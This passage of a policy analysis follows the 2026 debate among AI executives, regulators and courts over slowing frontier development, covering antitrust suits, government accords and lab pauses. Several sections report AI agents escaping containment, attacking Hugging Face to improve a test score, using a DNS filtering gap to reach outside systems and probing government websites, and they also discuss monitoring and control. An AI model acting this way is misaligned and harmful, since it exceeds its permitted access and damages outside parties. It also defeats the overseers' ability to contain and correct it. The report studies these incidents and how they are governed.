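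The estimate is rough and came from a man trying to reassure his customers. An average also hides companies that are waiting for something current models cannot do, such as a startup whose product needs a more reliable agent. Still, other executives had described the same situation. SAP's Christian Klein had said he knew of no customer whose AI project lacked computing power, and Karp's complaint about worthless tokens suggests that many companies had not yet learned to use what they were buying. Karp might blame the models for this, in which case better ones would help.

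Altman told the audience that it was dangerous for a lab to say it would slow down only if its rivals did. He called the escape of OpenAI's agents a wake-up call and said the industry was moving into a third phase, in which AI would make decisions continuously and on its own initiative. His remark about rivals fits Anthropic's conditional offer in June better than its unconditional promise in September to admit evaluators. OpenAI's own framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor did so first.

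Altman was right that a lab with good evidence that its next model is dangerous should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Conditional promises serve a different purpose by giving a rival that would otherwise race a reason to slow down. A lab can sensibly make both unconditional and conditional promises.

Huang disagreed with both men. "We don't need any new laws," he said in his Dreamforce keynote (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought a company that isn't confident a product is safe should not release it, but that this was no reason for the whole industry to slow down. He also thought existing product liability law was enough to punish companies for defects. According to 虎嗅网, he saw no upper limit to investment in computing infrastructure, much of which pays for Nvidia's chips.

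Benioff's position was closer to Huang's. He said later that the labs could set their own pace and must be accountable. When ABC7 San Francisco asked him whether AI needed new laws, he replied that "we already have regulations around the models". In January he had wanted Congress to change the law so that technology companies would be held responsible for harm. In September he still wanted accountability but seemed less interested in new legislation.

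Salesforce might benefit from a slower pace. Investors had worried that AI would replace business software, a fear the industry nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse" after software as a service, the subscription model on which Salesforce depends. Benioff called it "crazy nonsense", and Huang agreed, as Moore (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the SaaSpocalypse is 'crazy nonsense'*. If the fear is justified, slower AI development would give Salesforce more time to adapt, but Benioff could hardly ask for a slowdown on that ground without alarming his shareholders.

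LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), a French account, misleadingly presents the day as a unanimous rejection of slowing down, with Amodei slightly open to it. That description fits Huang, but Altman wrote on X in the same period that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Amodei had just published a plan for slowing down. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately for several weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry. Three days after the conference, chatbot subscribers sued the developers, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down.

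### Microsoft wants more people to decide

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke in 2026 as both a developer and a deployer. In July he raised a concern similar to Karp's, but more calmly. Higgins quotes him doubting that a company that is "just a consumer of a foundation model" can keep its value, let alone add to it. The issue mattered to Microsoft, which was struggling to stay at the forefront of AI. A report that Starbucks was using AI to replace software from Microsoft and IBM had also briefly shaken both companies' shares.

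In September Nadella supported the call for a slower pace. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes him as welcoming the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right". He also liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he objected to leaving control over pacing to the frontier labs, writing that it must not belong to "a handful of entities". He wanted broad representation from other companies, countries and fields, including universities.

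These two wishes can conflict. If each participant independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed limit and all must agree, three labs will reach agreement about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), but ten participants only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Nadella did not ask for everyone to have a veto, and a body that decides by majority would avoid most of this problem. But it would have to persuade or force the outvoted labs to comply, which would probably require government involvement.

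Amodei and Altman could answer that they had already asked for government involvement. Nadella's objection applies mainly to the period before any public body exists, when a few labs might agree on limits among themselves. Customers would then have no say in when they got their next model. His concern was reasonable, and it also suited his company, which might not have been included in those negotiations.

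Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote a more critical essay about Anthropic. He shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely, and described controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity as "already an immense challenge". But he accused Anthropic of treating Claude like a person, and thought that treating models this way made the risks worse. Presumably he feared that people would hesitate to restrict or switch off something they regarded as a person. The argument also gave Microsoft a way to distinguish its models from a competitor's.

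Microsoft included similar ideas in a draft code of conduct for its models that month. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the second requirement would not have attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing a rule is much easier than getting a model to follow it in unfamiliar situations.

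In October Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. A bank does not let one employee both request and approve a large payment, however trustworthy they seem, and it could apply the same rule to an AI agent.

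This approach to safety lets a deployer limit the damage a model can do without waiting for the developer to perfect the model or for rivals to agree on anything. It would help with ordinary failures at any pace of development, but it gives less protection against a model capable enough to get around the controls, the case that worried Amodei.

### Zuckerberg and Huang on acting alone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the clearest argument from a frontier developer against coordination. In a post on X quoted by Huamani, he wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace and can do so by itself. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

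He was right that a lab can slow down alone, as OpenAI had done in August. The developers' better reply is that slowing alone is not enough, as OpenAI's chief scientist had written in his September essay. It is also expensive. Altman pointed out that safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring "have significant costs". Altman thought these measures were worth the expense and said that competition could not justify recklessness, but a lab that disagrees can skip the measures.

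Liability is supposed to correct this by making the careless lab pay, and it works well for harms that a company can afford. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to train a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders would spend no more than that to remove the risk, and liability would not deter it at all from risking a disaster that nobody survives.

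Courts also need to know who is responsible. OpenAI took days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own test, and a more capable model might leave fewer traces. Amodei, too, wants companies to be liable for harm, but he wants evaluators and common standards as well. According to Kelly, Meta's agents were among those involved in recent security incidents, which makes Zuckerberg's confidence in each lab's own precautions harder to share.

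Huang relied on market forces, arguing that each company should pace itself until it is confident it has something customers will appreciate, and that safety and innovation can advance together. This is often true of products. A hospital that finds errors in one transcription system can buy another, so the seller has good reason to fix the errors.

The market works less well when the one harmed is not the customer. Hugging Face had not bought the models that attacked it, and one of them was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so no buyer could have punished OpenAI by switching to another developer. Huang's rule applies when a company decides whether to release a product. Zuckerberg's is broader because he wrote about how fast labs train their models, but each lab would judge for itself whether it was going too fast.

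A few days earlier, OpenAI had responded to the claim that no new laws were needed with a post by Chris Lehane calling for mandatory national safety requirements, with common tests, independent assessments and incident-reporting rules. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would support international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". In 2025 he had asked the White House for relief from state laws. He still preferred one national framework, but he now also wanted binding rules.

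Other rivals were more sympathetic to the plan. Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's essay, suggested earlier in the summer that competitors should get a week or two to test each other's new models. He doubted officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready, and thought rivals would have an incentive to keep one another honest.

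Rivals would look hard for faults, but they might exaggerate them to delay a competitor. They would also learn a lot about its best model before anyone else. An independent evaluator has less reason to exaggerate but may lack a frontier lab's staff and computing power. Rivals could report faults and an independent team could check them.

### Supply chain, market position or belief

By the end of September the best-known companies had taken these positions.

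| Company | Role | Position on a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Called for it and promised embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Developer | Supported it and promised embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Developer; Google is also a supplier and deployer | Agreed with the direction |
| xAI | Developer | Musk endorsed it without promising anything |
| Meta | Developer and deployer | Opposed coordination |
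| Microsoft | Developer, deployer and supplier | Supported it, but under broader control |
| Salesforce | Mostly a deployer | Labs should set their own pace |
| Palantir | Mostly a deployer | Wanted control over its AI, not slower AI |
| Nvidia | Supplier | Opposed it |

A company's place in the supply chain predicts a fair amount of the disagreement over slowing development. Most of the developers were in favor, the main chip supplier was against, and the two deployers wanted other things. But it does not explain why Meta disagreed with the other developers, or clearly predict Microsoft's position. It is also not obvious in advance that developers would be the ones asking to slow down, since they recover much of a model's cost in the months after its release. Perhaps they see the dangers first because the models misbehave in their laboratories, in which case a company's role matters mainly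 because of what its people learn in it.

Commercial position looks like a more promising explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and may have wanted to stay there, while Zuckerberg wanted to compete with labs whose prices he called "very extreme". Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up. Microsoft was worried about depending on other companies' models and asked for a say in how fast those models improved.

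A company behind the leaders can gain or lose from a slowdown, depending on the rules. Suppose Meta is six months behind. If a limit halves the leader's speed but doesn't affect Meta, Meta catches up in a year, because it makes 12 months of progress while the leader makes six. If the limit halves both companies' speed, Meta needs a year just to reach the point where the leader is today, and the leader is still ahead. A company in Meta's position should therefore welcome a limit it expects to slow only the leader and object to one it expects to slow both equally.

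Zuckerberg could have asked for a limit on the most capable models. That would have given a cheaper competitor time to catch up, and customers who could not get a better model might have paid more attention to price. Instead, he opposed coordination altogether. Musk, whose company was not leading the race either, took the opposite position. Commercial interest explains little about either man's position if it can be used after the fact to explain both.

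Beliefs about the risk fit these two better. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter before xAI had a model to protect or promote. Zuckerberg has long been more optimistic. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem, and Sankar thinks talk of extinction distracts people from careful engineering. Beliefs also explain the timing, since Amodei said the events of the summer had changed his mind about how urgent it was to slow down. Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares could instead explain the timing, although their chief executives were telling investors that the product might be catastrophic.

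It is easy to argue in a circle by inferring what people believe from their position and then using that belief to explain the position. Self-interest can also shape sincere beliefs, so someone who sells chips may find it easier than others to believe that the world needs more of them.

Disagreements inside a company avoid this problem, because everyone there shares the same place in the supply chain and the same commercial position. At Meta, the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and dozens of his colleagues signed the July statement on pacing, while Zuckerberg dismissed other labs' fears. The most natural explanation is that they disagreed about the risk or how to respond to it. An employee risks less than a chief executive by signing, and some of Zhao's colleagues may hold different amounts of stock, but neither seems enough to explain the difference.

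Commercial motives alone do not easily explain Amazon's actions either. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, which uses its chips. Yet Higgins reports that in June the government stopped Anthropic from exporting its new models after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had quietly raised concerns. Amazon also trains models, so it could gain something from a delay for Anthropic, but it is hard to see how it could have expected to profit overall.

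A leader's beliefs seem to best predict whether they thought the industry should slow down, while their company's commercial position seems to better predict the terms they wanted. Nadella and Amodei both thought alignment needed more time, but Amodei wanted frontier developers, including Anthropic, to agree on limits, while Nadella wanted a much larger group to decide.

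## September to December 2026: competition law, governments and China

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei asked developers to slow down together, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that runs the Grok chatbot. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. American competition law might forbid such an agreement even if rival labs trusted one another enough to make one.

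### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The textbook example is a cartel whose members agree to produce less so that prices rise. AI developers that agreed to slow down could still sell as many subscriptions, but their customers would get fewer improvements for the money. Suppose four labs that would each release a better model every three months agree to release one every six. Someone paying $20 a month would then spend $120 between upgrades instead of $60.

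US antitrust enforcers have treated slower innovation as a restraint before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. The labs would say that their delay, unlike the carmakers', makes the product safer. But safety is a weak defense in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to weigh whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

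Shared safety standards are easier to defend than a shared limit on speed. If labs agree to have outsiders test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, a lab that prepares well can still release before its rivals. An agreement that no lab may release more than two models a year removes that advantage. A standard so strict that no lab can meet it is harder to distinguish from a limit on speed, because it works as a halt.

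Competition law also makes conditional commitments risky. A lab may lawfully slow down alone, and a rival that notices may independently decide to do the same. But if a lab promises to slow down if others do, which is the way out of the prisoner's dilemma, it invites rivals to respond, and a court might treat their response as an agreement. Felstead (2026) warned of this obstacle in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic had raised the idea of a verified joint pause.

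### The subscribers' case

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They filed the suit in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies made most of the deal in public on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favorably to Amodei's essay. They say the deal began with the employees' July statement, which mentioned the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone.

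The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the developers' fear of AI, saying it "could kill us all" if self-serving agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

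To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and the public statements don't look much like one. Musk promised nothing when he wrote that Amodei was right. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, which leaves OpenAI free to train as fast as it likes. The plaintiffs would also struggle to identify a model that reached subscribers late because of a deal, since OpenAI's August pause came before the essay. The private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about a safety body could matter more.

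Even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that slower progress had made each subscription worth $1 less per month, and 20 million people had paid for six months, the companies would owe $360 million.

### A waiver for safety talks

Amodei had written in his essay that the US government did not have to take part in talks between labs, but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not have to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

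Both could be right, because they meant different measures. OpenAI can admit evaluators and improve its monitoring without a deal with a competitor, but Amodei's second step, a joint limit on the rate of progress, requires one.

A waiver from the administration would only partly protect the labs. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue them, but private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, could still sue. Full protection would require an act of Congress. At a Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

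The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include many companies that buy AI, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell labs, for example, that they may share testing methods and incident reports but not release dates. Such guidance would help with common standards, but it could not legalize a joint limit on the pace of development if the law forbids one.

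### What Washington agreed to

President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Huamani reports that Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also refused a pause.

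The administration was more willing to ask for precautions. On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters, the White House added deadlines on December 3, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

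None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. This probably explains why Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had argued against coordinated pacing, could accept them. The Accord should also carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to limit speed, because companies can all hire auditors and still compete.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, is named for the power to shut down an AI system in an emergency. That power is useful once something has gone wrong, but it does not limit how fast a developer can train new models.

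An international declaration was no stricter about the speed of development. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

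### The China objection

Trump's main argument against slowing down was that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously. He thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

If Chinese labs keep up their speed, each month of American delay shortens that lead by a month. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. With a 12-month lead, an extra year would leave the two countries level, and two would put China a year ahead. American labs can therefore delay by only about the length of their lead without falling behind, unless Chinese progress slows too.

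China might slow somewhat without any agreement. If American labs slowed, Chinese labs that use distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would have to wait longer for better models to copy. Amodei also wants to hold China back deliberately. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his proposals to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers, protect model weights and crack down on distillation. If these measures halved China's pace, American labs could halve theirs without losing ground.

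Much of the cost would fall on suppliers. A chipmaker could lose its Chinese customers under this plan even if American developers bought as many chips as before. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have long disagreed about China and open models.

Export controls also make it harder to ask China to cooperate. In his September essay, Amodei described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world. Beijing called the American appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. His objection to the hostility in the American proposals does not amount to a refusal to discuss a slower pace.

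Scholars had raised more specific doubts in June, when Anthropic proposed a joint pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) repeated American critics' suspicions about the company's coming share sale and noted that Anthropic released two new models five days after its proposal. It also questioned whether a pause could cover the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic wanted to bind only labs at or near the frontier, and few organizations can afford to train models at that level.

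The Fudan analysis is strongest on verification. Anthropic had itself admitted that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and improvements to algorithms can't be seen from outside. There are no agreed standards for checking compliance and no independent body to do it. AI might also advance by several generations while diplomats negotiated. Secrecy on the American side is another obstacle. In May the US defense department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, would put AI on its classified networks, where Chinese inspectors would presumably not be allowed to see how it was used.

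Pacing would be even harder to verify than a pause. During a pause, inspectors who know where the large computing clusters are only have to check that nobody is using them to train a frontier model. A pacing agreement allows training, so inspectors would have to measure how quickly the models are improving, which requires access to the secrets that Amodei wants to protect from China. An embedded evaluator can do this inside an American company, but neither government seems likely to give the other's evaluators the access an employee has.

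During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his November essay. A hotline does not slow development, but it could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If runaway agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese bank, for example, a US official could call Beijing and explain. The lab would first have to know what its agents had done, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI initially did not.

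### Five principles for a law

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit on the pace of development have not made an agreement with one another. In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed one based on five principles. He argued that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, since one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were safe.

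The table below draws on Stanton's account and Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Slight |
| **Testing and auditing** | Pass tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; the government could block a release, internal use or a training run | Stops models that pose an unacceptable risk |
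| **Embedded evaluators** | Give outsiders roughly the access an employee has | None directly, but they could check the other rules |
| **Speed limit** | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | Limits how fast AI can speed up its own development |
| **Pacing** | Hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Slows developers whose safeguards lag |

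The first two principles cover models that a company uses only internally, such as OpenAI's escaped prototype. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, a tendency to escape human control, and other threats to national security.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train, and he considers this the most far-reaching part of the essay. He is right that no frontier developer could be sure of finishing a model if an agency could stop training partway through. California's SB 53 does not give the state that power.

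Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined administrative procedure when it blocks a model. A skeptic could call this a way to protect Anthropic from its regulator. Amodei answered that objection in a December 7 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. In his experience, an agency that has to justify its decisions in court is often stricter than one with unlimited discretion, which may be lenient because nobody forces it to examine a case rigorously. This is plausible, but a careful procedure takes time, so it would protect the public only if a suspect model stayed blocked until the agency and the courts had finished.

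In September, Amodei had considered two methods for the fifth principle, limiting the computing power that labs use for capabilities research and setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds, because a developer can get past one by making its model safer. Parekh points out that a limit on computing would also have directly reduced demand for chips, so thresholds are less of a threat to Nvidia. But like OpenAI's proposed limits, thresholds would do little to slow a developer whose safeguards were already good enough.

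### How the speed limit would work

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement. Amodei does not think AI can yet build its own successors without people, but he expects that it could soon and considers this dangerous. He suggests a waiting period during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days, although Anthropic has adopted only 14, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

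Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The times are 120 days, 60, 30, 15 and so on. The total never reaches 240 days, however many models the lab builds, so progress accelerates without limit within eight months. Now add a wait before each new model can start helping, and ignore whatever the lab achieves with its older models in the meantime.

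| Waiting period | Time to build the second model | Time to build the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | under 4 days |
| 14 days | 74 days | about 18 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | about 64 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | about 94 days |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at first, but its effect grows as development speeds up, because the wait stays the same length while the other steps get shorter. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait limits a lab to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. Twenty-six generations a year would still be alarmingly fast, which is a good argument for the longer waits that Amodei recommends but has not adopted.

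The rule has gaps. It covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. It could also keep using its previous model for research, though this would matter less if that model were much weaker. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as research on capabilities, which is difficult because a technique that helps people understand a model may also help them make it stronger.

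### A floor for the states

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants a federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety rules, so that states could go further in most areas. He favors this because Congress may be slow to respond when models change. In the December post he also credited Anthropic with a key role in passing an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country, which a federal ceiling could override.

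Anthropic has not always been so clear about this. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that Congress could override state laws if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. The override would be "surgical" and leave subjects like child safety and consumer protection to the states. Then someone leaked a draft of federal legislation that Anthropic had written, and critics accused the company of lobbying for something weaker than it advocated in public.

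Amodei conceded in December that the draft's language on preemption was too broad. He said he had not read it because his staff wrote it quickly after requests from congressional offices and nobody was seriously trying to pass it. His explanation is believable, since by his own account he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 in 2024, but it does less to ease concern about what a congressional office might have done with the text.

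The usual complaint about state laws is that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. This argument is fairly weak for rules on frontier models, because only a handful of rich companies have to follow them. It is stronger for rules on how AI is used, which can apply to every hospital and employer that operates in several states. Mowshowitz would accept some federal preemption on content labeling, deepfakes and child safety, but none on frontier models. That division would suit many deployers better than Anthropic's June proposal, which left most rules on uses to the states.

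Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton reports that Senate Democrats promise to make AI a top priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

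Amodei also believes, based on SB 1047, that such a bill will almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supports it or stays neutral. Anthropic was still small in 2024, but it is now large enough to be that company. OpenAI's position is less clear. Parekh notes that the limits Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30 included no role for government and no means of enforcement, though OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety requirements in September. OpenAI might well support compulsory testing but oppose an agency that could stop its training runs.

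## July to December 2026: what developers did after calling for a slower pace

OpenAI stopped part of its training in August 2026 and again in September. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until January. Both companies also released their strongest public models so far in the same months. Four questions help in judging how much restraint each company showed: what it gave up, what it lost as a result, whether outsiders can check, and whether the measure slowed development or only release.

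A company's motive for slowing down matters less than whether it does, because a lab that stops training for lack of chips slows down just as much as one that stops out of fear.

| Measure | Given up | Cost | Can outsiders check? | Slowed development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Two weeks of some training; its largest planned run put on hold | Delay to later models, length unknown | Hardly | Yes, in part |
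| **OpenAI's September pause** | About six days of frontier training; one run abandoned | Computing already spent on that run | Hardly | Yes, briefly |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Some secrecy | Staff time, embarrassing findings | Partly | Not directly |
| **Models kept internal** | Sales of those models | Lost revenue | Hardly | No, and may speed it up |
| **Anthropic's pretraining delay** | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Evaluators could | Probably, by less than six weeks |
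| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Two weeks of a new model's help with capabilities research | Small so far | Evaluators could | Slightly |
| **Anthropic's staff transfers** | The work of over 100 capabilities staff | Slower research | Evaluators could | Probably |

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause came in early August, when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Tests had suggested that Astra might be able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them by itself. On August 18, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet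 Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

When OpenAI paused work on Astra, it was partly keeping an earlier promise. Its tests indicated that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the pause began. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were, and it was also planning to revise the framework.

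Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. There was therefore no missed launch for customers to complain about or for outsiders to use in measuring the delay.

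OpenAI's new monitoring may slow its research more than the pauses did. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covers. Work that used to take 100 units of computing now takes 120, so with a fixed supply of chips OpenAI can do about 17 percent less of it. The August and September pauses together lasted about 20 days, or 5.5 percent of a year. The comparison assumes that computing limits the research. It applies only to the work OpenAI monitors, but that includes all reinforcement learning in which its strongest models use tools.

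OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved since July, when Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI had connected it with its own test.

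On September 25, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as internal use of those models with tools. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept working. OpenAI also decided not to restart the run in which the agent had escaped, even though the training already penalized such escapes. Instead, it would begin a new run with more work on alignment. Abandoning the old run sacrificed the computing already used on it. Outsiders don't know how much that was, because they don't know how far the run had got.

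Hours after disclosing that its agents had taken actions nobody asked for on federal government websites, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

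OpenAI resumed training on October 1, six days later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. It seems to have announced this only on October 23, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, an outsider could reasonably have believed that OpenAI was still paused. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have waited those three weeks unnecessarily, more than three times the length of OpenAI's own pause.

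Some people doubted that safety was the reason at all. 刘 reports online speculation that labs might use safety to explain away a training run that was going badly. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists other explanations cynics might offer: the leading labs wanted to shut out competitors, cut their spending before selling shares, or had run out of computing power. He thinks it is also possible that the labs did not like what they saw at the frontier.

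If a run was already failing, OpenAI gave up little by stopping it. But a pause was also commercially risky because it could give OpenAI a reputation for falling behind when some of its investors were already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion.

### What the evaluators found

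Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators after September. Embedded evaluators do not slow a lab's training, but they can make its reports about itself more accurate. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated how much development was accelerating.

OpenAI had outside help too, from METR and Redwood Research, a research group that works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. 华尔街见闻 reports that the two groups found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected with its agents, so the break-in at Hugging Face looks much less like an isolated accident.

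METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI could be useful for a joint slowdown. Anthropic doesn't want OpenAI to see its methods, and OpenAI presumably feels the same, but METR could look at both companies' records and tell each whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing how either trains its models. An agreement would then depend heavily on METR, which would need enough money and independence to tell either company unwelcome news.

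### Strong models that customers cannot buy

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their employer could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

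Anthropic is right about this, since OpenAI's escaped prototype was an internal model. Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it. But it can also speed up development, because a lab can run experiments on the chips that would have served customers.

Deployers may fare worst under such an arrangement, because it would slow their progress but not the labs'. A software company would keep paying for an older model while its supplier used a much better one, perhaps to develop competing products.

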